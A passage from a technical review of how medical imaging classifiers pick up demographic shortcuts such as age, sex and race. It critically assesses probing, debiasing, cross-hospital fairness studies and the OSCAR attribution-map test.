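The researchers also tested each model on the other hospital's data and found similar gaps, which they took as another sign that the test patients were responsible. This is weak evidence because a model could learn the same shortcut from either training set. In both, Black patients had effusion less often than White patients (33% versus 41% in CheXpert, 16% versus 27% in MIMIC-CXR).

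Glocker and colleagues next trained a multitask model, a single network with separate output layers for disease, sex and race. If race helped to predict disease, forcing the network to encode race should have improved its diagnoses, but the AUCs for disease hardly changed. They argue that the ordinary disease model had not already encoded all the race information it could use, because it encoded much less than the multitask model. The average AUC for race was about 0.17 lower with a probe on the disease model than with the multitask model. But a model can rely on weakly encoded information, and a shortcut can shift one group's scores without much effect on the overall AUC.

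Finally, the researchers examined the features themselves using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which features vary most. They plotted 3,000 resampled CheXpert patients, 1,000 from each racial group, along the first four directions. In the disease model, sick and healthy patients separated clearly along the first direction, while race and sex showed no obvious pattern. In the multitask model, the first direction mostly reflected sex, the second disease, and the third and fourth race. This resembles the example with $h_1 + h_2$ and $h_1 - h_2$, where the network encodes race in a direction that doesn't affect the diagnosis.

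The statistical tests did, however, find differences in the output scores, which the diagnosis depends on. The disease model's effusion scores had a different distribution in Black patients than in White patients (p = 0.00025), even though the test set was balanced for age and prevalence. The model might have used race, or Black patients' effusions might have been smaller, or their labels less accurate. Glocker and colleagues conclude that they "could not find strong evidence" that the models used race directly or indirectly, and warn that their plots could miss weak relationships.

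### Changing how much the model encodes

Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, change how a model encodes an attribute and observe how its diagnoses change. Their main example is a model that detects pleural effusion in chest X-rays, with age as the attribute. Age affects the risk of disease, so some reliance on it may be legitimate. They therefore count reliance on age as a shortcut only if it affects fairness without considerably improving performance.

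They start by adding a second output layer that predicts age from the same features. During training, the shared layers, with weights $\theta$, receive updates from both tasks:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta\big(L_{\text{disease}} + \lambda L_{\text{age}}\big).$$

Here $L$ is the error on each task and $\eta$ is the step size. A positive $\lambda$ pushes the shared layers to encode age, a negative $\lambda$ pushes them to discard information about age, and zero gives an ordinary disease model. The researchers trained 125 models, using 25 values of $\lambda$ with five random seeds for each.

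They then froze each model, trained a new probe to predict age from it, and used the probe's average error to measure how strongly the model encoded age. Guessing the average age for everyone gave an error of 13.6 years, and a network trained only to predict age had an error of 6.4 years. The probe on the ordinary effusion model had an error of 11.9 years.

To measure fairness, they fitted two logistic curves for each model, one for how the chance of a positive prediction changes with age among patients with effusion, and one for patients without it. If $\beta_1$ and $\beta_0$ are the slopes, the unfairness, which they call separation, is

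$$s = \frac{|\beta_1| + |\beta_0|}{2}.$$

A value of 0.02 per year means that the odds of a positive prediction change by a factor of $e^{0.2}$, or about 22%, for each decade of age. (Brown and colleagues describe this as a change in performance, but the slope of a logistic curve refers to odds.)

The last step is to calculate the rank correlation, across all the models, between how strongly a model encodes the attribute and how unfair it is. If the models use the attribute as a shortcut, those that encode it more strongly should be less fair, which would appear in the table as a positive correlation.

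| Prediction | Attribute | Training data | Correlation | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Effusion, chest X-ray | Age | Original | 0.22 | 0.016 |
| Effusion, chest X-ray | Age | Skewed by age | 0.67 | < 0.001 |
| Effusion, chest X-ray | Age | Balanced by age | −0.12 | 0.22 |
| Enlarged heart, chest X-ray | Race | Original | 0.47 | < 0.001 |
| Acne, skin images | Age | Original | 0.18 | 0.075 |

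The effusion results come close to a test with a known answer. In the original data, patients with effusion were about three years older on average than those without it. Brown and colleagues dropped selected patients to widen this difference to 11 years or to remove it. As expected, the correlation rose in the first case and disappeared in the second.

The same experiment shows that how well a model encodes an attribute is a poor guide to how much it relies on that attribute. Among models that encoded age about equally well, with probes that predicted it to within 8.5 to 9.5 years, the average separation was 0.0016 for those trained on the balanced data and 0.0384 for those trained on the skewed data. These separations correspond to changes in the odds of 1.6% and 47% per decade.

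For race, Brown and colleagues trained models to detect an enlarged heart in CheXpert X-rays of Black and White patients. Models that encoded race more strongly had larger differences in error rates between the two groups, and some of the fairer models were as accurate as the original. This is better evidence of reliance than any probe result because the researchers changed the encoding themselves. But the correlation covers the whole range of $\lambda$, including models trained to encode race more strongly than usual. It therefore shows that this type of model will use race information if it has it, but it is less clear how much the ordinary model does. The result does not contradict the findings of Glocker and colleagues, who studied different diagnoses.

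The acne model was much less fair than the effusion models, with a separation of 0.058 to 0.076, and patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the others. But Brown and colleagues found no significant correlation and concluded that something else probably caused most of the unfairness. For example, acne may look different in older patients, or the labels may be worse. However, the correlation of 0.18 is close to the 0.22 they count as evidence of a shortcut for effusion. Each correlation comes from at most 125 models, so chance alone would move it by about 0.1, and the two results may not really differ.

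The test also requires retraining the model many times. A developer can do this, but a hospital that has bought a finished model usually cannot.

### Where in the network a bias appears

With synthetic images, researchers can know the answer in advance. In *Towards objective and systematic evaluation of bias in artificial intelligence for medical imaging* (2023), Stanley and colleagues create each subject by slightly deforming an average brain MRI scan. Subjects with the "disease" get an extra deformation in one region, and subjects in the "bias" group get one in another. In one version the bias region is next to the disease region, and in another it is in the opposite hemisphere.

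Their later study, *Where, why, and how is bias learned in medical image analysis models* (2024), measured how strongly each layer of a disease classifier encoded these effects. The biases appeared throughout the network, but stronger encoding did not necessarily mean that the classifier used them as a shortcut. When the images contained several biases, differences in brightness influenced shortcut learning more than differences in shape. If chest X-ray models behave the same way, differences in exposure may be a bigger danger than differences in anatomy, but the evidence for this is weak because the study tested only one type of network on synthetic brain images.

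*Look What the Probes Dragged In!* attached 17 probes at successive depths of MedCLIP, a model pretrained on chest X-rays and text. The probes predict disease rather than a patient attribute. The researchers measured each probe's confidence as the distance of its predicted probability from 0.5, then compared confidence on X-rays with and without a chest drain. For pneumothorax, confidence stayed low through the first 13 blocks of the network and then rose sharply for patients who had the disease.

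The researchers interpret the late rise as a sign of a localised shortcut, the drain. But the rise also occurred in patients with pneumothorax and no drain, so the later layers may have been detecting the disease itself. The AUC differed little between the two groups of X-rays (0.840 with a drain and 0.812 without). The drain labels are also unreliable, since three of the five "no drain" images the researchers checked contained one. A comparison between X-ray machines at a Spanish hospital was even less certain, because one machine had only four positive cases. At that hospital, the final probe's predicted probabilities for pneumothorax matched the true frequency of the disease about equally badly in men and women.

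Separating the features during training is a more direct approach. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, split a network's features into two parts, $z_1$ for the diagnosis and $z_2$ for the confounder. In their chest X-ray task, the diagnosis is effusion and the confounder is sex. Training minimises

$$L_{\text{classification}} + \lambda\, D(z_1, z_2),$$

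where $D$ measures how statistically dependent the two parts are. One choice for $D$ is distance correlation, which is zero only if they are independent. Afterwards, researchers can check whether patients still cluster by sex in $z_1$.

Across two medical datasets and a set of handwritten digits, methods of this kind improved accuracy when the training data contained a strong false association. The best models combined them with rebalanced training data. Rebalancing probably helps because it removes the correlation between attributes. When effusion and sex are correlated in the training data, features that predict both well cannot also be independent. Müller and Berens also found differences between the methods' internal features that did not appear in their classification scores, so two models with the same accuracy may differ in how well they separate the diagnosis from the confounder.

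### Corrected models at new hospitals

*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is the largest study of encoding and fairness. The researchers trained 3,456 models on MIMIC-CXR, varying the diagnosis, the attribute, the training method, its settings and the random seed. They defined the fairness gap as the difference between groups in the rate of missed disease. It reached 30 percentage points between age groups.

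For each model they also trained a probe. Models whose features predicted the attribute better tended to have larger fairness gaps:

| Diagnosis | Attribute | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No finding | Age | 0.82 |
| No finding | Sex and race together | 0.81 |
| Enlarged heart | Age | 0.81 |
| Effusion | Race | 0.71 |
| Pneumothorax | Sex | 0.59 |

Yang and colleagues take this to confirm that the models use demographic shortcuts. The correlations are strong, but they come from comparing models with different training settings, and a setting could affect encoding and fairness separately. For instance, longer training might make a network encode everything better and also fit the majority group more closely. Brown and colleagues' experiment is more convincing because it changes the encoding on purpose.

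The two studies seem to disagree about whether encoding predicts unfairness because they make different comparisons. Yang and colleagues compared models trained on the same data, so the association between attribute and disease was fixed. Brown and colleagues compared balanced and skewed data, which changed that association, and found that equally strong encoding had very different consequences.

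Yang and colleagues then tried to correct the models. One method prioritizes the group with the largest training error, and another removes group information from the features with the same kind of reversed update that Brown and colleagues used. On held-out MIMIC-CXR patients, these methods could nearly close the gaps with little loss of AUC. However, for "no finding", models with smaller gaps in error rates had larger gaps in calibration, meaning that a predicted risk of, for example, 30% was closer to the true risk in one group than in another.

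The corrections often failed to carry over to other hospitals. The researchers tested the models on five external datasets to see whether those that were fairer on the original data were also fairer elsewhere. The correlation between original and external fairness was 0.98 for effusion and age. It was −0.50 for pneumothorax and the combination of sex and race, so models that were fairer on the original data tended to be less fair on the external data. The correlation was negative in five of the 16 combinations of diagnosis and attribute and only weakly positive in three more. Overall accuracy, however, carried over well in every case.

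A "no finding" model trained on CheXpert missed disease about equally often in women and men when tested on CheXpert. On MIMIC-CXR, which comes from a different hospital, its miss rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, a difference that could not have been predicted from the CheXpert results.

Yang and colleagues also asked which model a developer should choose if only home data are available. On average over 42 settings, choosing the model that encoded the attribute least gave smaller external gaps than choosing the model with the smallest home gap. The reported p-value of about $10^{-93}$ greatly overstates the certainty, because it appears to come from comparing 1,000 random resamples of the same 42 settings, and more resamples would have made it even smaller. The evidence on race comes from only two of the datasets, MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, because the others don't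 record it.

Even a model chosen this way may still encode some information about the attribute. *SHORTKIT-ML*, a toolkit for detecting shortcuts in medical image features, cites analyses in which directions associated with bias persisted after researchers tried to remove them.

### Auditing outcomes or explaining mechanisms

These results bear on a dispute over what a hospital should require before it uses a model. Ghassemi, who worked on both the race study and the study of new hospitals, has argued alongside Oakden-Rayner and Beam that current explanation methods offer a "false hope" for decisions about individual patients. They recommend thorough validation of a model's performance instead. Glocker and colleagues also argue that no inspection tool can replace well-designed validation studies.

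The case for auditing outcomes is that missed diagnoses harm patients, and a hospital can count them by group without knowing the cause. An audit would detect unfairness caused by bad labels or unusual symptoms as well as by shortcuts. In Trafton's report for MIT News, *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*, Haoran Zhang advises hospitals to evaluate any outside model on their own patients, because a developer's fairness guarantee may not hold for those patients. The study's preprint, *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023), suggests that monitoring a model where it is deployed may be more useful than a guarantee supplied with it.

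Finding the mechanism matters because an audit describes only the hospital where it took place. Suppose the version of the invented pneumonia classifier that uses contrast moves to a hospital where every patient is X-rayed on the older machine, which produces lower-contrast images. The racial gap that came from the two clinics' different machines would disappear, but the model would miss more pneumonia in everyone. Someone could predict this from the hospital's equipment list if they knew that the cue was contrast, but not if they knew only the error rates by race at the first two clinics.

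The remedy also depends on the cause. If a model is unfair because it uses age, removing age from its features may help. If it is unfair because older patients' acne looks different, it needs to be trained on more images of older patients. An audit would find the same gap between age groups in both cases.

Both sides need data that may be hard to get. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between miss rates of 20% and 25% at the 5% significance level, an audit needs about 1,100 patients with the disease in each group. In MIMIC-CXR, 3.4% of X-rays show a pneumothorax, so an audit for that diagnosis would need roughly 32,000 X-rays per group. Four of the six chest X-ray datasets in Yang and colleagues' study do not record race. If doctors at a hospital systematically overlook a disease in one group, labels based on their diagnoses will hide the model's failure to detect it.

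Nobody has found a mechanism for race. *Mask of Truth* notes that methods for detecting and reducing bias often look for a single type and require someone to know or label it beforehand. However, developers may not need the full mechanism. In *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization*, Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2024) propose a way to estimate, without external data, how well a model will generalise. Yang and colleagues' rule for selecting models also uses only home data, and it favoured models that were fairer elsewhere without identifying any cue.

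A local audit is the more reliable test for a hospital that can collect enough labelled cases, because even the best selection rule only makes a good choice of model more likely. The rule is more useful to a developer who has to choose a model before the new hospital has X-rayed any patients.

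## Comparing a diagnostic model's maps with those of an attribute classifier

A computer can compare two attribution maps even when a person can't interpret them because the cue is invisible. If the maps for a disease model and a sex classifier highlight the same parts of an image, the disease model may be using information about sex. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* introduced OSCAR, a statistical test based on this idea, in December 2025. Its medical experiments examine sex in chest X-rays and brain MRI. An earlier brain MRI study by the same group also includes race.

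### From three sets of maps to one correlation

OSCAR compares three networks. The audited model predicts a disease and may have learned a shortcut. The reference model predicts the same disease but was trained on data in which the disease is about equally common in men and women. The attribute classifier learns to predict sex from the reference model's training images.

An attribution method, usually Grad-CAM, produces a map for each network on every image in a separate test set. A program divides each map into regions, such as the cells of a 16 by 16 grid, averages the scores within each region, and ranks the regions from most to least important. It then takes each region's median rank over all the images. These median ranks form the network's profile, which has 256 values for a 16 by 16 grid. Ranking removes differences in scale between networks, and the median limits the influence of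 a few unusual maps.

A high correlation between the audited model's profile and the sex classifier's doesn't prove much, because both may simply favour the middle of the chest over the empty corners. OSCAR therefore uses a partial correlation. It predicts each of these two profiles from the reference model's profile with a straight line, and correlates what the lines leave unexplained. If $r_{TS}$ is the correlation between the audited model and the sex classifier, and $r_{TR}$ and $r_{SR}$ are their correlations with the reference, the result is

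$$\rho = \frac{r_{TS} - r_{TR}\,r_{SR}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{TR}^2)(1 - r_{SR}^2)}}.$$

Suppose that $r_{TS} = 0.8$. If the correlations with the reference are 0.5 and 0.3, the partial correlation is $0.65/0.826 = 0.79$, so the reference explains almost none of the similarity. If they are 0.9 and 0.85, the partial correlation is $0.035/0.230 = 0.15$, so the reference explains nearly all of the similarity, even though that model was unlikely to use sex.

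To test significance, the program shuffles the regions 10,000 times and counts how often chance produces a correlation as strong as the real one. Shuffling treats neighbouring regions as independent, which they aren't. The Grad-CAM map of a ResNet50, one of the networks in the study, has only 7 by 7 cells before stretching, so the 256 regions of each map are computed from at most 49 separate values. Chance correlations are typically about 0.06 with 256 independent values and about 0.14 with 49. The test can therefore make a correlation of 0.2 look significant when it isn't, though this hardly matters for a correlation of 0.9.

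More seriously, the partial correlation can be positive without any shortcut. Suppose all three profiles consist of the same underlying pattern plus independent noise, so that every pair has a correlation of 0.8. The partial correlation is then $0.8/1.8 = 0.44$, because controlling for a noisy reference removes only part of the common pattern. A single significant result is therefore weak evidence of a shortcut. It is more informative to check whether the correlation changes when the shortcut does.

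OSCAR also produces a map. Let $z_{T,i}$ and $z_{S,i}$ be the unexplained parts of the two profiles in region $i$, standardised to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The region's contribution is their product, and the contributions add up to the partial correlation:

$$c_i = z_{T,i}\,z_{S,i}, \qquad \rho = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i.$$

### Models trained to confuse sex with disease

The researchers created the shortcut by choosing training images. For pleural effusion in CheXpert, they used 4,975 X-rays of women with effusion and 4,975 of men without it, but only 25 of women without effusion and 25 of men with it. A network that recognised sex and ignored the fluid would classify 99.5% of these images correctly. All the X-rays were anteroposterior, so the network could not infer a patient's sex from the view. The researchers trained the reference model on 2,500 images from each of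 the four groups.

They did the same with CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, where the label was blond hair and the attribute was gender. For Alzheimer's disease, they used brain scans from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), and the audited model's training data included 140 men but only two women with the disease.

The table gives the partial correlations for these skewed models, with ranges over different ways of dividing the images into regions. It also gives the AUC of a probe that predicts sex or gender from the skewed model's features and, separately, from those of the balanced reference.

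| Task and network | Partial correlation | Probe AUC, skewed | Probe AUC, balanced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blond hair, ResNet50 | 0.96–0.97 | 0.982 | 0.972 |
| Blond hair, InceptionV3 | 0.85–0.86 | 0.944 | 0.942 |
| Effusion, ResNet50 | 0.90–0.92 | 0.924 | 0.909 |
| Effusion, InceptionV3 | 0.76–0.80 | 0.877 | 0.758 |
| Alzheimer's disease, ResNet50 | 0.89 | 0.793 | 0.756 |

The researchers then added more exceptions to the skewed data, increasing each small group from 25 images to 500, 1,000, 1,500 and finally 2,000. As the shortcut became less useful, worst-group accuracy rose and the partial correlation fell, becoming negative for hair colour and moving towards zero for effusion.

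The probe did much worse at distinguishing the models. For effusion with ResNet50, its AUC was 0.924 for a model that got only 26% of its worst group right and 0.909 for the balanced reference. The AUC did fall noticeably with InceptionV3, but an auditor would not know in advance whether it would fall for her network. Removing the direction that the probe had found from the models' features hardly changed the predictions. The researchers conclude that no single direction accounts for the models' reliance on sex. Other directions may contain the same information, so the small change doesn't show that the models ignored sex.

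On chest X-rays, the partial correlation fell as the researchers balanced the data, but the raw correlation between the audited model and the sex classifier barely changed. If the reference and the sex classifier also stayed the same, the fall came from a rise in the audited model's correlation with the reference, meaning their maps were becoming more alike. For example, with invented values of 0.8 for both $r_{TS}$ and $r_{SR}$, raising $r_{TR}$ from 0.5 to 0.95 lowers the partial correlation from 0.77 to 0.21. Growing similarity to the reference fits a weakening shortcut, but only if the reference is a good example of a model without one.

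The result does not depend much on the random start. The researchers trained each network on CelebA from 100 random starts, and the partial correlations stayed similar.

An auditor who has the labels and balanced test set that OSCAR requires can also compute worst-group accuracy, which revealed all of these shortcuts without any maps. OSCAR mainly adds a location for the shortcut, so it matters whether that location is correct.

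### Reducing the influence of the marked regions

If OSCAR marks the regions where a model picks up the shortcut, giving those regions less weight should make the model fairer. The researchers made a second contribution map for the task, showing where the audited model agreed with the reference after they had removed what the sex classifier explained. They subtracted this map from the first. They then replaced the network's plain average of its final feature maps with a weighted average that favoured the task regions over the sex regions.

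They tuned the strength of the weighting on three quarters of the test images and measured the result on the remaining quarter, repeating this with each quarter held out in turn. As a control, they made ten shuffled maps by moving the original map's values to distant positions. The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent, with standard deviations across the shuffled maps.

| Task and network | Original model | OSCAR's map | Shuffled maps |
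| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blond hair, ResNet50 | 20.8 | 74.8 | 21.1 ± 19.8 |
| Blond hair, InceptionV3 | 17.2 | 38.0 | 27.1 ± 10.9 |
| Effusion, ResNet50 | 25.9 | 30.3 | 21.2 ± 15.0 |
| Effusion, InceptionV3 | 34.6 | 33.4 | 26.1 ± 11.5 |

For faces with ResNet50, the attribute map clearly marked the right places, pointing to the lower face for gender, while the task map pointed to the hair. For chest X-rays, the weighting raised worst-group accuracy by four points in one network and lowered it by one point in the other. The researchers suggest that the fluid's location varies between patients, so no single map of the task regions fits everyone. They also say they may have applied the weighting at the wrong layer.

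One map for a whole dataset can also hide a shortcut that affects only some images. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) therefore computes the contributions for each image and sorts them into eight recurring patterns. It replaces Grad-CAM with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score backwards through the network and divides it among the inputs of each layer. The skew was milder, with 500 images in each small group and 4,500 in each large one.

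For effusion, the accuracy gap between the best and worst groups was 37 percentage points in a vision transformer and 41 in ResNet50. Using the recurring patterns to weaken the sex regions and strengthen the task regions inside the network reduced the gap by 12.8 points in the transformer but only 0.1 in ResNet50. Using each image's own map reduced it by 6.5 points in the transformer and 5.2 in ResNet50. Suppressing shuffled regions did not help either network. This is better evidence that the maps mark the correct locations in X-rays than the first study provided, especially for the transformer.

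Covering parts of the X-ray gave less consistent results. Covering the eighth of each image with the highest sex contributions, according to that image's own map, shrank the gap by 11.8 points in ResNet50 but widened it by 3.2 points in the transformer. Covering random regions in ResNet50 shrank the gap by 2.1 points, with a standard deviation of 7.9 points between trained models, so chance could explain part of the 11.8-point reduction.

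In the new maps, the sex contributions lay mostly over the breast shadow and the lower areas outside the lungs. The OSCAR paper had described the sex cue in these X-rays as diffuse, though it noted that the InceptionV3 maps looked more localised than the ResNet50 ones. How diffuse a cue appears may therefore depend partly on the network and the attribution method. A radiologist can recognise breast tissue, so the method led to a hypothesis that people can test by editing the image.

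### Race in brain MRI

The study that led to OSCAR is the only one in this line of work that tests for a race shortcut. In *Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases*, Achara, Puyol Anton and colleagues (2025) first showed that networks could recognise sex and race in brain scans from three datasets. They then trained models to detect Alzheimer's disease in ADNI scans, using data in which the disease was associated with sex or race, and reversed the association in the test data. Performance dropped sharply in the sex experiments and less in the race experiment. The researchers had only 85 Black patients and could not create an equally strong association for race.

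To compare maps, they ranked the regions of a brain atlas by each model's Grad-CAM scores. They subtracted the reference model's ranks from those of the skewed model and from those of the attribute classifier, then correlated the two sets of differences.

| Experiment | ResNet50 | SwinTransformer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sex, first skew | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| Sex, opposite skew | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Race | 0.32 | 0.08 |

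Subtracting the same reference ranks from two sets of ranks makes the differences correlate even when the two sets are unrelated. If all three sets are unrelated and have equal variance, half the variance of each difference comes from the shared reference, so the expected correlation is 0.5. The result is the same if every pair of sets is equally correlated. The correlation of 0.85 is well above 0.5, while 0.59 is only slightly above it and both race results are below it.

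The researchers recognised the dependence and ran an additional permutation test. The result was significant for the first sex skew in both networks and for race in the SwinTransformer, where the correlation was only 0.08. The paper does not say whether the test was two-sided. If it was, the race result could mean the correlation was unusually low, which would be evidence against shared regions. These maps are not good evidence of a race shortcut, although one remains possible given the drop in performance.

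Even a strong match between the maps in a brain region would not show what the networks had detected there. Avci, Achara and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Sources of Demographic Predictability in Brain MRI*, addressed this by splitting each scan into an image of the anatomy, with most of the scanner's effect on contrast removed, and a list of numbers describing that contrast. They trained separate classifiers on the anatomical images and the contrast numbers, using three pooled datasets. They reported balanced accuracy, which is the share of correct answers in each group, averaged over the groups, so chance is 0.5.

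| Attribute | Original scan | Anatomy | Contrast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sex | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| Race | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.68 |

When trained on one dataset and tested on another, the contrast classifiers often did no better than chance, while the anatomy classifiers for race still scored between 0.82 and 0.99. Most of the signal that carries over between hospitals therefore seems to come from the shape and size of brain structures. The separation of anatomy from contrast is imperfect, since a scan's scanner and protocol group, out of 15, could still be identified from the anatomy images 42.5% of the time, against 6.7% by chance. The finding may not apply to chest X-rays, where acquisition settings affect the image differently.

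### What a match between maps can mean

Two networks can use the same region for different reasons. Fluid from an effusion collects at the bottom of the chest, where breast tissue also affects the image. If an audited model gives more importance to the lower chest than the reference does, it might be using breast tissue to recognise women, or it might be relying more on the fluid. The partial correlation with the sex classifier could rise in both cases. Changing the breast shadow while leaving the fluid alone would distinguish the two cases.

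The reverse error is a bigger concern for race. Networks can predict race from many separate parts of a chest X-ray. If exposure were the cue, a race classifier could measure it at the shoulders and a disease model in the lungs, so their maps would not match even though both used the same property. A low correlation between the maps therefore cannot rule out that the disease model uses race.

The correlation can also be low because the reference model uses the same shortcut as the audited model. Balancing the training data by sex stops sex itself from predicting the label, but other cues that go with sex can still predict it. In the 2026 study by Achara and colleagues, effusion models trained on balanced data still had accuracy gaps of 10 to 12 points between groups. If the reference shares part of the audited model's shortcut, the partial correlation removes that part as though it were legitimate.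 The invented result of 0.15 could come from such a reference as easily as from an audited model with no shortcut. The OSCAR paper accepts this limitation and treats the reference only as an approximation.

Ranking regions discards information about how much a model relies on each one. Three regions with scores of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01 get the same ranks as three with scores of 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04. If a cue affects the whole image evenly, it has no specific location, so the scores are nearly tied and small fluctuations can decide their order. The resulting profile then has little to do with the cue.

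The contribution maps can also mark regions that are unimportant to both networks. If a corner of the X-ray is 1.5 standard deviations less important than predicted in both profiles, its contribution is $(-1.5) \times (-1.5) = 2.25$, the same as for a region equally far above the prediction in both. The 2026 study separated the two cases and found that the recognisable structures, such as the breast shadow, came from regions that both networks ranked higher than predicted. Regions that both ranked lower formed diffuse patterns or followed the borders of the image. An auditor should therefore examine the two types of region separately.

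The comparison also requires images aligned so that each region covers roughly the same anatomy in every patient. This is realistic for frontal chest X-rays and for brain scans registered to an atlas, but much less so for photographs of skin lesions. The comparison also needs attribute labels, and enough images in every combination of disease and attribute to train the reference. A hospital could train the reference and the attribute classifier for a purchased model, but would still need access to the model's internals to compute a Grad-CAM map.

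The artificial skews are also far stronger than most natural associations. In CheXpert, 33% of Black patients and 41% of White patients have effusions. At those rates, 46% of a training set with equal numbers of both groups would be exceptions to the rule that White patients have effusions and Black patients don't. The partial correlation for sex in the same dataset was already close to zero when 40% of the data were exceptions. A shortcut based on such a weak association could affect some diagnoses without producing a correlation that OSCAR would detect.
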